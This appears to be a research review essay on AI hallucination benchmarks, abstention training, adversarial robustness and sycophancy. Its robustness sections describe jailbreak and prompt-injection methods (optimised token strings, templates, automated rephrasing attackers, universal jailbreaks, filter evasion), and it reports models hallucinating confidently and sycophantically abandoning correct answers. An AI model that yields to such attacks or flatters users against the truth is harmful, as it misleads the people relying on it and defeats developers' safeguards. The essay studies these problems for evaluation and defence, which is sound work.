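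Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks graded answers only as right or wrong. The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an honest "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. They argue that adding more hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing. They want the main benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the confidence threshold in the prompt. A single model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers, whereas without a stated threshold, how often a model should decline to answer depends on a penalty it hasn't been given. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a version of the work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) again blame hallucinations on both next-word prediction and grading by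 accuracy.

I find the arithmetic convincing, but it doesn't show that grading is the main cause. Benchmark scores usually influence training indirectly, when developers use them to choose between versions of a model. Grading affects training more directly in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where the checker typically gives 0 to both wrong answers and abstentions.

The argument also assumes that the model has a usable estimate of its own confidence, which Kalai and colleagues' opening example makes seem doubtful. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A model that could tell it was guessing and followed the instruction would have abstained. Changing the penalty does not help a model that can't tell it is guessing, or one that can tell but has not learned to abstain.

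Post-training may even damage the confidence estimates. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" leave out hedged answers and don't distinguish a trivial slip from a dangerous falsehood. They add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because under right-or-wrong grading a model that finds nothing still scores better on average by guessing.

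### A benchmark that penalises guessing

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with such a penalty, built for Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The test has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics across six fields, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy for leading models. The tested models had no search tools and were told in the prompt that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer.

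One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is wrong, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as an abstention. A reply that admits ignorance but names two possible answers also counts as an abstention, even if one of them is right. With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct and $i$ incorrect answers, and $a$ abstentions, the scores are

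$$\text{index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The index subtracts 1 point for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% confident. The prompt doesn't mention this threshold. A model that followed the instruction very strictly and answered only when 90% sure would score lower for being too cautious.

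When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only 3 of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more questions correctly.

Among models with published weights, accuracy rose clearly with the number of parameters, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Two of Nvidia's models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, scored higher on the index than others of similar or larger size. On a later leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. This fits the information explanation, since a model needs very few parameters to decline nearly every question.

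MiniCPM's result also shows why a low hallucination rate means little by itself. The table gives results for larger models on the first version of the benchmark, as percentages. I calculated the "wrong" column and DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from the published scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25 | 21 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 64 |
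| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, July 2026 | 37 | 53 | 84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43 | 53 | 94 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, April 2026 | 37 | 60 | 96 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro and the April version of Flash nearly always give an answer when they don't know the correct one, while GLM-5.2, released two months later, attempted only 47% of the questions.

Their models' hallucination rates range from 26% to 96%, even though all these developers compete on much the same benchmarks, which suggests that grading is not a complete explanation. Either the incentive it creates is weak enough for developers to resist, or some of them care more about other things.

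Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, GLM-5.2 scores 4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores −10. With a penalty of 0.5, which Jackson and colleagues suggest a future version could use, DeepSeek V4 Pro would be slightly ahead, at about 17 to GLM-5.2's 15, because it answers many more questions correctly. A low-knowledge model that abstains reliably can still be a good choice when it has a search tool, since it can look up what it would otherwise decline to answer.

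### The latest rates

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the benchmark with a new version, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones, and added new ones. It now grades answers with a different model and warns that scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable.

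On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon is second with 11% and has the highest net score (formerly called the index), 54. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46.

We can estimate from these figures how often the last two models were wrong. Claude Fable 5.1's net score is 22 points below its accuracy, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, for a hallucination rate of around 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. The Claude model answered more questions correctly, but the Gemini model was much better at declining those it couldn't answer. If a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct one does good, Gemini 4 Carbon is the more useful model on these questions.

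Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. This isn't directly comparable with the 4% rate because the questions changed, but that change probably doesn't explain most of the difference. Removing easy questions lowers accuracy but hardly affects the hallucination rate, which is calculated only from questions the model failed to answer correctly. The new and corrected questions could matter more, though an 84-point shift from them alone would be surprising.

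The scores don't show how Google achieved this. It could have trained the model to abstain, improved the model's estimates of its own confidence, or made it follow the prompt's instruction more strictly.

DeepSeek's two versions of V4 Flash make a cleaner comparison, because they took the same version of the test and have the same architecture and 284 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy stayed at 37% from April to July while the hallucination rate fell from 96% to 84%. That amounts to about 7 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, with no measurable change in the model's knowledge. The new version also improved at coding and other tasks, so abstention may not have been a goal of the extra training.

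Artificial Analysis has also partly adopted the remedy that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Its main model ranking, the Intelligence Index, now gives a 10% weight to accuracy on this benchmark and a 5% weight to avoiding hallucinations. If a model answers half the questions correctly and abstains on the rest, one more correct answer raises its score as much as one wrong answer lowers it. Guessing therefore improves its expected score only when it is more than 50% confident.

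### Conversations and repeated questions

Models can admit ignorance about most easily when a short question explicitly invites them to abstain. *HalluHard* (2026) tests them in conditions closer to ordinary use, with 950 multi-turn conversations on legal, research, medical and coding subjects. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and more than 30% with it.

These percentages don't measure the same thing as Artificial Analysis' rates. *HalluHard* checks the claims a model makes and counts a claim as a hallucination if its reference or its content is ungrounded. Its rate therefore isn't a share of the questions the model failed to answer, and a model with a 4% rate on one test could easily have a far higher rate on the other.

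Conversations are harder partly because each answer contains many claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with 20 claims has only a 36% chance of being entirely true. The model also has to decide separately whether to abstain on each claim, for example by leaving out a date or a citation while keeping the rest. An early mistake can also affect later turns, because the model's previous answers are part of its input. The *HalluHard* results vary with the turn, as well as with the model's capability, how much it reasons and the type of data.

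Asking the same question repeatedly also reveals errors that a single attempt can miss. Small risks add up, as they do with repeated jailbreak attempts. If a model guesses wrongly 5% of the time on a question it can't answer and otherwise abstains, ten people asking independently have a 40% chance of getting at least one false answer between them.

Asking a model the same question several times can help detect guesses, because invented answers tend to vary. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, a clear sign that it didn't know the date. Repetition works less well when a model has a systematic fault. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten attempts, and a user who saw the same number several times might reasonably have trusted it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and got the right answer, 1. The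 better method fixed the error, so the model had no reason to abstain.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Reinforcement learning can use the same penalty as a benchmark. Training can compare each answer's score with its group's average, as Olmo 3's did. For example, a group of eight might contain two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions.

| Answer | Right-or-wrong reward | Relative to average | Reward with a penalty of 3 | Relative to average |
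|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.75 | 1 | +1.88 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.88 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −3 | −2.13 |

Training with the right-or-wrong reward discourages abstentions exactly as much as wrong answers, while adding a penalty for wrong answers encourages abstentions. But training can only reinforce abstentions if the model sometimes produces them. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, neither reward provides a training signal, so developers may first need supervised fine-tuning to make the model abstain occasionally.

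Training a model to say "I don't know" is difficult because the right examples depend on what that model knows. Using "I don't know" as the answer to a question about a fact the model has stored teaches it to withhold knowledge, and training it to answer a question it can't answer may teach it to guess. Developers would have to test the model on each question first, much as Gekhman and colleagues did to sort facts into known and unknown.

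Even perfect training of this kind loses some correct answers. Suppose a model's confidence is accurate and it is given 500 questions, 100 at each of five confidence levels (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%).

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 250 | 250 | – | – |
| Answer only above 50% | 160 | 40 | 210 | 90 |
| Answer only above 75% | 90 | 10 | 240 | 160 |

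Moving from the second policy to the third avoids 30 more wrong answers but loses 70 correct ones. This is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, but not if it is 1. A developer therefore can't choose a good level of abstention without deciding how heavily to penalize errors, and the right penalty is different for a pub quiz and a drug dose.

These numbers also depend on the model's confidence being accurate. If the answers it rates at 90% are right only 60% of the time, the strictest policy gives 60 correct answers and 40 wrong ones. With a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, that policy scores −60, which is worse than declining every question.

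DeepSeek V4 Flash seems to have reduced its wrong answers while losing unusually few correct ones. If it had stopped guessing on questions where it was 30% confident, it would have lost 3 correct answers for every 7 wrong ones it avoided. Instead, its share of correct answers stayed the same to the nearest percentage point. Perhaps it declined mainly questions it had little chance of getting right, or the new training improved its recall enough to make up for the loss.

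Rewarding abstention could also interfere with training that improves recall. Yang and colleagues' reinforcement learning worked well on questions that the model had originally got right only about one time in ten. A penalty for wrong answers teaches the model to abstain on those same questions. Once it reliably abstains, it stops producing the occasional correct answer that recall training would have rewarded. Training recall first and abstention second would probably avoid most of this interference.

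It is harder to tell whether abstention learned on one kind of question transfers to others. Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. But the index combines knowledge with abstention, so a model may lead in law simply because it knows more law. A direct test would reward abstention during training on some of the 42 topics and measure hallucination rates on the rest, then repeat the measurement in conversations and without the instruction to admit ignorance. If the rate fell only under the original prompt, the model would have learned to follow an instruction rather than developed a general habit of checking what it knows.

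## Why does adversarial robustness improve slowly?

Developers can train a model to resist a known attack within a few rounds. Resistance to attackers who can look for new methods improves much more slowly, because training covers only the attacks that developers thought to include, and an attacker needs only one that works. Expert testers can still break some of the best-defended systems, though it now takes them hours instead of minutes.

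### Average loss and worst-case loss

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, set the two goals of training side by side. Ordinary training looks for a model $f$ with a low average loss:

$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big].$$

Robust training looks for a model whose loss stays low after an adversary has altered each input in the most damaging way:

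$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D}\Big[\max_{t\in T} L(f(t(x)),y)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the right response, and $T$ is the set of ways an adversary can alter $x$ without changing the right response. The second formula is the min-max objective, and training on the altered inputs is adversarial training.

Chatbot training usually has the first form. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) defines the training goal as the average reward over a dataset of queries, minus a KL penalty. With 10,000 queries, losing one unit of reward on a single query lowers the average by as much as losing 0.0001 on every query. Reward lost on a query outside the dataset doesn't affect the average.

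Switching to the second formula is hard because the inner maximum is hard to compute. For images, $T$ might contain every tiny change to the pixels, and an optimiser can search that set fairly well. For language, $T$ includes every rewording that leaves a harmful request harmful, and nobody can list them all. Developers therefore train on the worst attacks they know. The loss on those attacks is a lower bound on the maximum, and reducing it needn't reduce the maximum.

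One explanation is that adversarial robustness looks unresponsive to post-training because researchers judge it by worst-case performance, while they judge most other properties by average performance. Refusal, bias and factual accuracy would all look worse if an adversary chose the test questions.

### Five hundred tries

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one failure in $k$ independent tries is $1-(1-p)^k$.

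| Failure rate per try | Chance of at least one failure in 500 tries |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 91.8% |
| 0.1% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 4.9% |

Halving a 1% failure rate hardly helps against an attacker who can try 500 times. Reducing it to 0.01% helps a great deal, but the score on a refusal benchmark would rise only from 99% to 99.99%, and a benchmark with a few hundred prompts could easily be too small to detect the difference.

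Real attempts are not independent, partly because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose the 1% average comes from a model that always fulfils one request in a hundred and never fulfils the other 99. An attacker who picks a request at random and tries it 500 times then has only a 1% chance of success.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in records of repeated attacks on 159 harmful prompts. The formula held for each prompt separately, but for most models the average over prompts rose more slowly. If $\text{ASR}_k$ is the share of prompts that an attacker breaks within $k$ tries, then roughly

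$$-\log(\text{ASR}_k) \approx a\,k^{-b}.$$

The average success rate rises slowly with more tries because some prompts almost never succeed. For example, if every prompt had a 1% chance of success per try, 500 tries would succeed 99.3% of the time. If the chances were spread evenly between 0 and 2%, the average would still be 1%, but 500 tries would succeed only 90% of the time, and reaching 99% would take about 5,000. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every prompt eventually worked on it, so its average success rate rose faster than the power law.

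*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law. In its model, prompts with extremely low success rates are rarer than a power law implies, and the number of prompts in a dataset affects the shape of the curve. Extrapolating from a hundred tries to ten thousand therefore gives different answers under the two models.

Attempts also affect one another. An adversary who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, so the chance of success may rise. It may also fall, because providers can react. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse more readily when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk.

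### What adversarial training achieves

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic study of adversarial training in language models. The researchers used Pythia models from about 8 million to 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. Most tasks were classification, such as deciding whether an email is spam or which of two replies is less harmful. The attacks added a string of tokens to the input, and the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly without the string.

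Increasing model size alone didn't reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, an attack that almost always worked on the smallest Pythia model worked less than 20% of the time on the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and on a task about word length, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models refused harmful requests more robustly, but they had already received safety training.

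For adversarial training, the researchers repeated a short cycle:

1. Attack the current model and add 200 of the altered inputs to a pool.
2. Train on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data.

After five rounds, the attack's success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to below 20%. More rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size, and accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved. Five rounds produce only 1,000 attacked examples, as many as the LIMA dataset contains. Judged by the number of examples needed, robustness to a known attack is one of the more responsive properties.

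Adversarial training protected models less against attacks that differed more from those used in training. Models trained against a strong attack also resisted a weaker one. When the researchers moved the adversarial string from the end of the input to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they used the same kind of attack but put the string at the start, no model reliably resisted it.

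Larger models also needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more computation that they used more overall. Attackers' success rate rose smoothly with the amount of computation they used, against both ordinary and adversarially trained models.

### Doubling both budgets

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues estimated how much computation $A$ an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after a developer has spent $D$ on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes the results fall roughly on straight lines, which means that

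$$A \approx c\,D^{s},$$

where $s$ is the slope of the line and $c$ sets its height. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence budget would double the cost of an attack. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling $D$ would raise the cost of an attack by only 41%, and the developer would have to quadruple spending to double it. When both sides double their budgets, the attacker gains.

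That comparison holds the model fixed. Larger models took more compute to attack when the same amount was used to defend them. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model will take more compute than defending it.

This extrapolates a long way from a graph of Pythia models classifying spam under one type of attack. The slopes were worse for the defender when the attack was new. An attacker can also switch to a method that needs less compute, and the comparison would then need a different line on the graph.

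How often each side must repeat its work also matters. Howe and colleagues' main attack optimised a separate string for every input, while a developer trains a model once and protects every user. That favours the defender, but an attacker can also reuse work by finding a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safety training) that works on many requests.

### More time to reason

Adversarial training requires guessing the attack in advance. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tried the more general approach of giving two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more compute at inference time, with no adversarial training for the tasks they tested.

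Longer reasoning worked best where the rules were clear. In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage in which an adversary tried to change its answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page containing planted instructions (a prompt injection). In many of these settings, attacks succeeded less often as reasoning grew longer, and eventually almost never. The attacks' success rate sometimes rose at first, because a model that barely reasons may be unable to follow the adversary's instructions either.

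Longer reasoning also helped against a fixed set of 35 jailbreaks. The researchers scored only the worst 10% of answers to each request, which comes closer to measuring the worst case than the usual average does.

Forty human testers then attacked o1-preview without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They looked for 20 successful prompts at each of five reasoning levels, and the researchers tried each prompt at the other four levels.

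| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

Testers needed roughly twice as many attempts per success at the highest reasoning level as at the lowest, but still fewer than 25 on average. The three middle levels took about the same number of attempts, and with 20 successes each, small differences between them mean little.

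Zaremba and colleagues found that extra reasoning didn't help a model resist an automated attacker that kept rephrasing harmful requests and learned from each refusal. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. They attribute this to ambiguity, since the same information can have harmless and harmful uses. Once the attacker had removed any sign of bad intent, answering might not break the model's rules. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law better with more time but can't fix a vague one.

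That is a reasonable explanation of the scores, but it gives developers little reassurance, because a person who gets dangerous information through an innocent-looking question still has it. More reasoning can improve how a model applies a rule, but someone still has to decide what the rule should prohibit.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang et al., 2025) found much the same in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers varied the reasoning length from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With longer reasoning, QwQ-32B's resistance to prompt injection rose from about 35% to 75%, and its resistance to attempts to extract a secret from its instructions from about 60% to 80%. Qwen3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests stayed near 70% at every length.

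Wu and colleagues then looked at the reasoning itself, which some models show to users, and found that it became less robust as models reasoned more. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the share of prompt-injection tests in which the injection did not affect the reasoning fell from about 90% to less than 20%. On harmful requests, scores for the reasoning fell by 20% to 40%.

Longer outputs raise the risk in the same way as repeated tries. If each token has a probability of at least $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that $L$ tokens reveal something is at least $1-(1-p)^L$. If $p$ is one in 10,000, this minimum is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attacker's aim. A leaked password does damage wherever it appears in the output, but an injected command that the model mentions and then ignores may do none.

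Hiding the reasoning only partly solves the problem. A model that uses tools while it reasons can act on a bad instruction before it reaches its final answer, and some attacks get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning. An adversary can also try to make the model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found that o1-preview resisted one such attack much better than o1-mini. A provider can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.

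### The cost of breaking a model

Researchers usually measure attack success against the number of queries, but some attacks need far more computation per query than others. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) measured the computation, in trillions of arithmetic operations, that an attacker needs for half of a set of harmful requests to succeed. They compared the 8B Tülu 3 model at each stage of training under three kinds of attack: optimising a string of tokens using the model's weights, having another model refine the prompt, and applying ready-made templates. Each attack had ten queries per request.

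| Stage | Optimised string: cost (success) | Refined prompt: cost (success) | Template: cost (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59 (100%) | 11 (100%) | 9 (100%) |
| SFT | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52 (50%) |
| DPO | 521 (52%) | 80 (75%) | 41 (67%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 504 (54%) | 72 (79%) | 26 (90%) |

The model was most robust after SFT. Later training reversed much of that gain, most clearly against templates, the attack that takes the least effort. Olmo 3 7B also refused less often under role-play attack over the same stages. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewarding correct answers did little to maintain good refusals, but they didn't test either explanation.

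Later training designed for safety has had mixed results. Refined prompts broke a version of Qwen3-4B trained with safety-focused reinforcement learning less often than the ordinary version (75% against 98%). Templates broke the two about equally often (83% against 86%), but optimised strings broke the safety-trained version more often (67% against 36%). Its training had used attacks written in natural language, which optimised strings do not resemble. The effort needed to break it also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm.

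In the Qwen2.5 family, the optimised attack took 20 times as much compute on the 7B model as on the 0.5B model, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as much. Most of the 20-fold increase comes from the larger model's size rather than greater robustness, because a model with about 15 times as many parameters takes about 15 times as much compute to query. Template attacks still succeeded 94% of the time on the 7B model, compared with 99% on the 0.5B model.

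None of these runs takes long enough to deter a serious attacker. The slowest took about 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or three minutes per request. An attacker can also optimise a string on a small open model and use it on a larger one, which worked on 15% of requests when Ehghaghi and colleagues tried it.

They didn't test attacks designed around a particular defence, so the true costs could be even lower. They cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks broke 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported attack success rates near zero.

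### Can a prompt always bring back bad behaviour?

Some theoretical work suggests that the problem is deeper than a shortage of training. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

The weight $\alpha$ is how much of the model is badly behaved before it has read any prompt, and alignment training makes it small. But a prompt changes the weights. If the text looks more like something the bad component would produce, the model treats that component as more likely, much as a reader revises a guess about who wrote a letter. Suppose each sentence of such text raises the log of the odds by at least $\kappa$ on average. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will then bring the model's behaviour within $\epsilon$ of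 the bad component's, and that it needs only about

$$n = \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

sentences.

This result is discouraging because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only logarithmically as the bad component becomes rarer. From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ is between 18 and 30 and that $\kappa$ is between 5 and 20. If $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$, $\kappa = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. If further training made the bad component a million times rarer, the attacker would need about 1.4 more sentences. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add about 0.7 sentences.

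Ordinary post-training can't make $\alpha$ exactly zero. In the ideal case, training with a KL penalty only reweights the answers a model can already give, so any answer that has a positive probability before training still has one afterward.

The theorem by Wolf and colleagues requires more than a positive probability of bad text. The model must contain a component that behaves badly after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good component however long the prompt gets. A model trained to abandon harmful answers partway through may contain no such component, in which case the theorem doesn't apply. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the components of a real model, so they used copies of Llama 2 that they had fine-tuned to behave badly. The chat model lost its alignment after a few sentences, about as predicted.

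The theorem also assumes a model with fixed weights and no outside monitoring. A filter can block bad answers, and limiting prompt length can help if $\kappa$ is small. Wolf and colleagues recommend controlling a model's internal state while it runs. They also found that $\kappa$ was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the chat model. They conjecture that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt, which would make the training partly self-defeating.

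### How many examples robust learning needs

An older paper from image classification, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), studies a simple two-class problem in which each input is a list of $d$ numbers. The class shifts every number by about 1 in one direction or the other, and random noise of size about $d^{1/4}$ hides the shift. The numbers are informative only in combination, and a classifier can get 99% of new inputs right after seeing one labelled example.

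An adversary who can change every number by a small amount $\epsilon$ defeats that classifier easily. The classifier adds up all the numbers, using its one example as weights, and the true class contributes about $d$ to the total. The weights are mostly noise of size $d^{1/4}$. By pushing each number against its weight, the adversary can shift the total by about $\epsilon \times d \times d^{1/4}$. Averaging $n$ examples reduces the noise in the weights by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so the classifier withstands the attack only if

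$$\frac{\epsilon\, d^{5/4}}{\sqrt n} \lesssim d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \gtrsim \epsilon^2\sqrt d.$$

For a fixed $\epsilon$, the number of examples needed grows with $\sqrt d$, which is 1,000 for an image with a million numbers. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm can do much better on this problem.

The result depends heavily on the data. In a second problem, where every number is either 1 or −1, rounding the inputs first removes most of the adversary's influence, and one example is enough again. This may be why robust training worked well on handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white. Accuracy under attack was about 90% on the digits but 47% on small colour photographs, even though the photograph model had learned to withstand attacks on its training images.

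Later work has qualified the result in both directions. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes ways to narrow the gap and stresses that it depends on the data. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (2020) describes problems that a learner can solve only by going outside a given family of classifiers. As its title indicates, more data can also widen the difference between robust and ordinary models. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) adds that robust models need many parameters as well as many examples. Scale has helped with images. Zaremba and colleagues cite a model, trained on about five billion examples, that correctly classified 71% of attacked images and 84% of ordinary ones.

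It isn't clear how much of this applies to chatbots. The theory assumes a known set of small changes. When Howe and colleagues trained language models against a known attack, 1,000 attacked examples made them much more robust to it. The harder problem for language is finding out which changes to train on.

### Robustness in late 2026

A commercial chatbot combines a model with other defences. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists three layers: refusals that the model learns in post-training, classifiers that check for misuse, and later detection and disruption of threats. A jailbreak of the whole system has to get past both the model and the classifiers, so it is weak evidence of how robust either one is alone.

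Most government tests cover the whole system. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. For some kinds of malicious request, however, experts needed 40 times as much effort to break one model as to break another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works consistently across many harmful requests.

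*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the institute's attack team, reports that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Filters probably explain part of the difference between open and closed models, since someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave them out. Differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance ($R^2 = 0.097$), and Davies credits the improvement to engineering effort.

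Later systems have also failed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity query OpenAI supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) says the institute's team got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, possibly in the same test. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems. If such methods become widely available, the hours an expert needs will be a poor measure of how hard an attack is.

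Filters are classifiers, like most of the models in Howe and colleagues' experiments. They have the same worst-case problem as the models they protect, because an attacker can search for inputs that fool them. Adding a filter still helps. If 10% of attacks succeed against a model and the filter misses 5% of the resulting answers, only 0.5% of attacks get through. This assumes that the two fail independently, but an attacker will look for inputs that defeat both.

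The best recent evidence about the model itself comes from OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the company's set of jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of attacks that got past the model fell nearly fivefold within one generation. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training techniques. The company also reports fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless requests in its safety overview.

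Post-training can improve the robustness of a frontier model quickly, at least on a developer's own tests. OpenAI also checks Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and runs new automated attacks, but a refusal rate is an average over a set of attacks. If each new attempt had an 8.5% chance of success, a persistent user would need about 12 attempts on average to succeed. Stopping that user depends on the filters and on detecting the failed attempts before one succeeds.

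## How much depends on what the training signal can check?

Training improves a property most reliably when the grader can tell good answers from bad ones. A person or program can tell from the text alone that an answer refuses a request or contains a slur, but not that an obscure date is wrong, that a hiring recommendation would change with the applicant's name, or that a reworded prompt would have worked. This explanation accounts well for sycophancy. Attempts to make models more accurate with better graders have had mixed results.

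| Property | What the grader must know | What a label costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the request is harmful and the answer helps with it | A few seconds of reading |
| Bias | Explicit: what the answer says. Implicit: what the model would have said about someone else | Seconds for explicit bias, several matched answers for implicit bias |
| Factual accuracy | Whether each claim is true | A search for every claim |
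| Adversarial robustness | Whether any rewording would work | A search for an attack, which takes minutes on a small open model and hours on the best-defended systems |

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what happens when the grader can't see a difference. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the same prompt, it implies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{\,(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

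If a right date and a wrong date get the same reward, the last factor is 1 and their relative probability stays the same. If the wrong date appears in a more confident sentence that gets 0.2 more reward, its probability relative to the right date rises about sevenfold when $\beta = 0.1$.

### Training on what judges notice

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They checked whether the assistants praised a text more when the user liked it, backed down from correct answers, adopted a user's wrong guess, or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. All five were sycophantic. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

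To see whether human judgments encourage this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data using 23 features, and used those features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, though no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. People also favoured truthful replies.

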